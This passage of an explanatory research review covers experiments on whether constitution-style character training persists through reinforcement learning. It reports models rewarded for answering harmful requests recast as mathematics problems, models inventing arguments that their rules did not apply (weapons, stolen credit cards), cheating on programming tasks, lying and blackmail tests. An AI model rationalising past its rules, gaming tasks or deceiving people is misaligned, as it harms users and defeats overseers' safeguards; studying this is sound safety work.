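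This is the clearest support for the thin-layer view, but it comes from small models and multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared the probabilities of the listed options because the models often hedged or refused when they could write freely. Choosing "report the fabricated results" from two options is easier than deciding to report them in the middle of a task. The researchers also haven't tested whether the character persists through reinforcement learning.

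### When later training rewards something else

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them already trained on constitutional documents, and trained all four on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The three versions kept their advantage over the fourth, and their behaviour continued to improve. But the rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so the experiment did not test whether the advantage would last if the two conflicted.

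In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported weaker effects. The researchers trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs, and then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The two versions still differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In more realistic chats the difference mostly disappeared, although the version trained on well-behaved AIs did better on blackmail. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither version differed significantly from a model trained without these documents.

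OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AIs in general, whereas Anthropic used documents explaining one character's constitution and trained on them before some of the safety training. Either difference could explain the contrast. In the chats, training on either set of documents gave better results than training on neither, perhaps because any discussion of misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent to the model.

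Rewarding good conduct directly may have more lasting effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

The harshest test is to reward a model for breaking its own rules. Khursheed and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded models for answering them. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 they were about as harmful as the original model after the same training. Putting the constitution back in the prompt didn't restore their refusals.

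In the reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models now generated arguments that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. One wrote that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Another wrote that it must not cause serious harm, but that using stolen credit cards didn't count because nobody would be physically hurt.

The models evidently remembered their rules, but it is less clear whether they still held them. Their earlier training examples came from a model told to consider the constitution while reasoning, so mentioning a rule before acting may have become a habit that no longer affected the decision.

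Some of the character did survive in behavior the new training didn't directly reward. After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated on short writing tasks only about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, they lied hardly any more than before, while the original model lied more.
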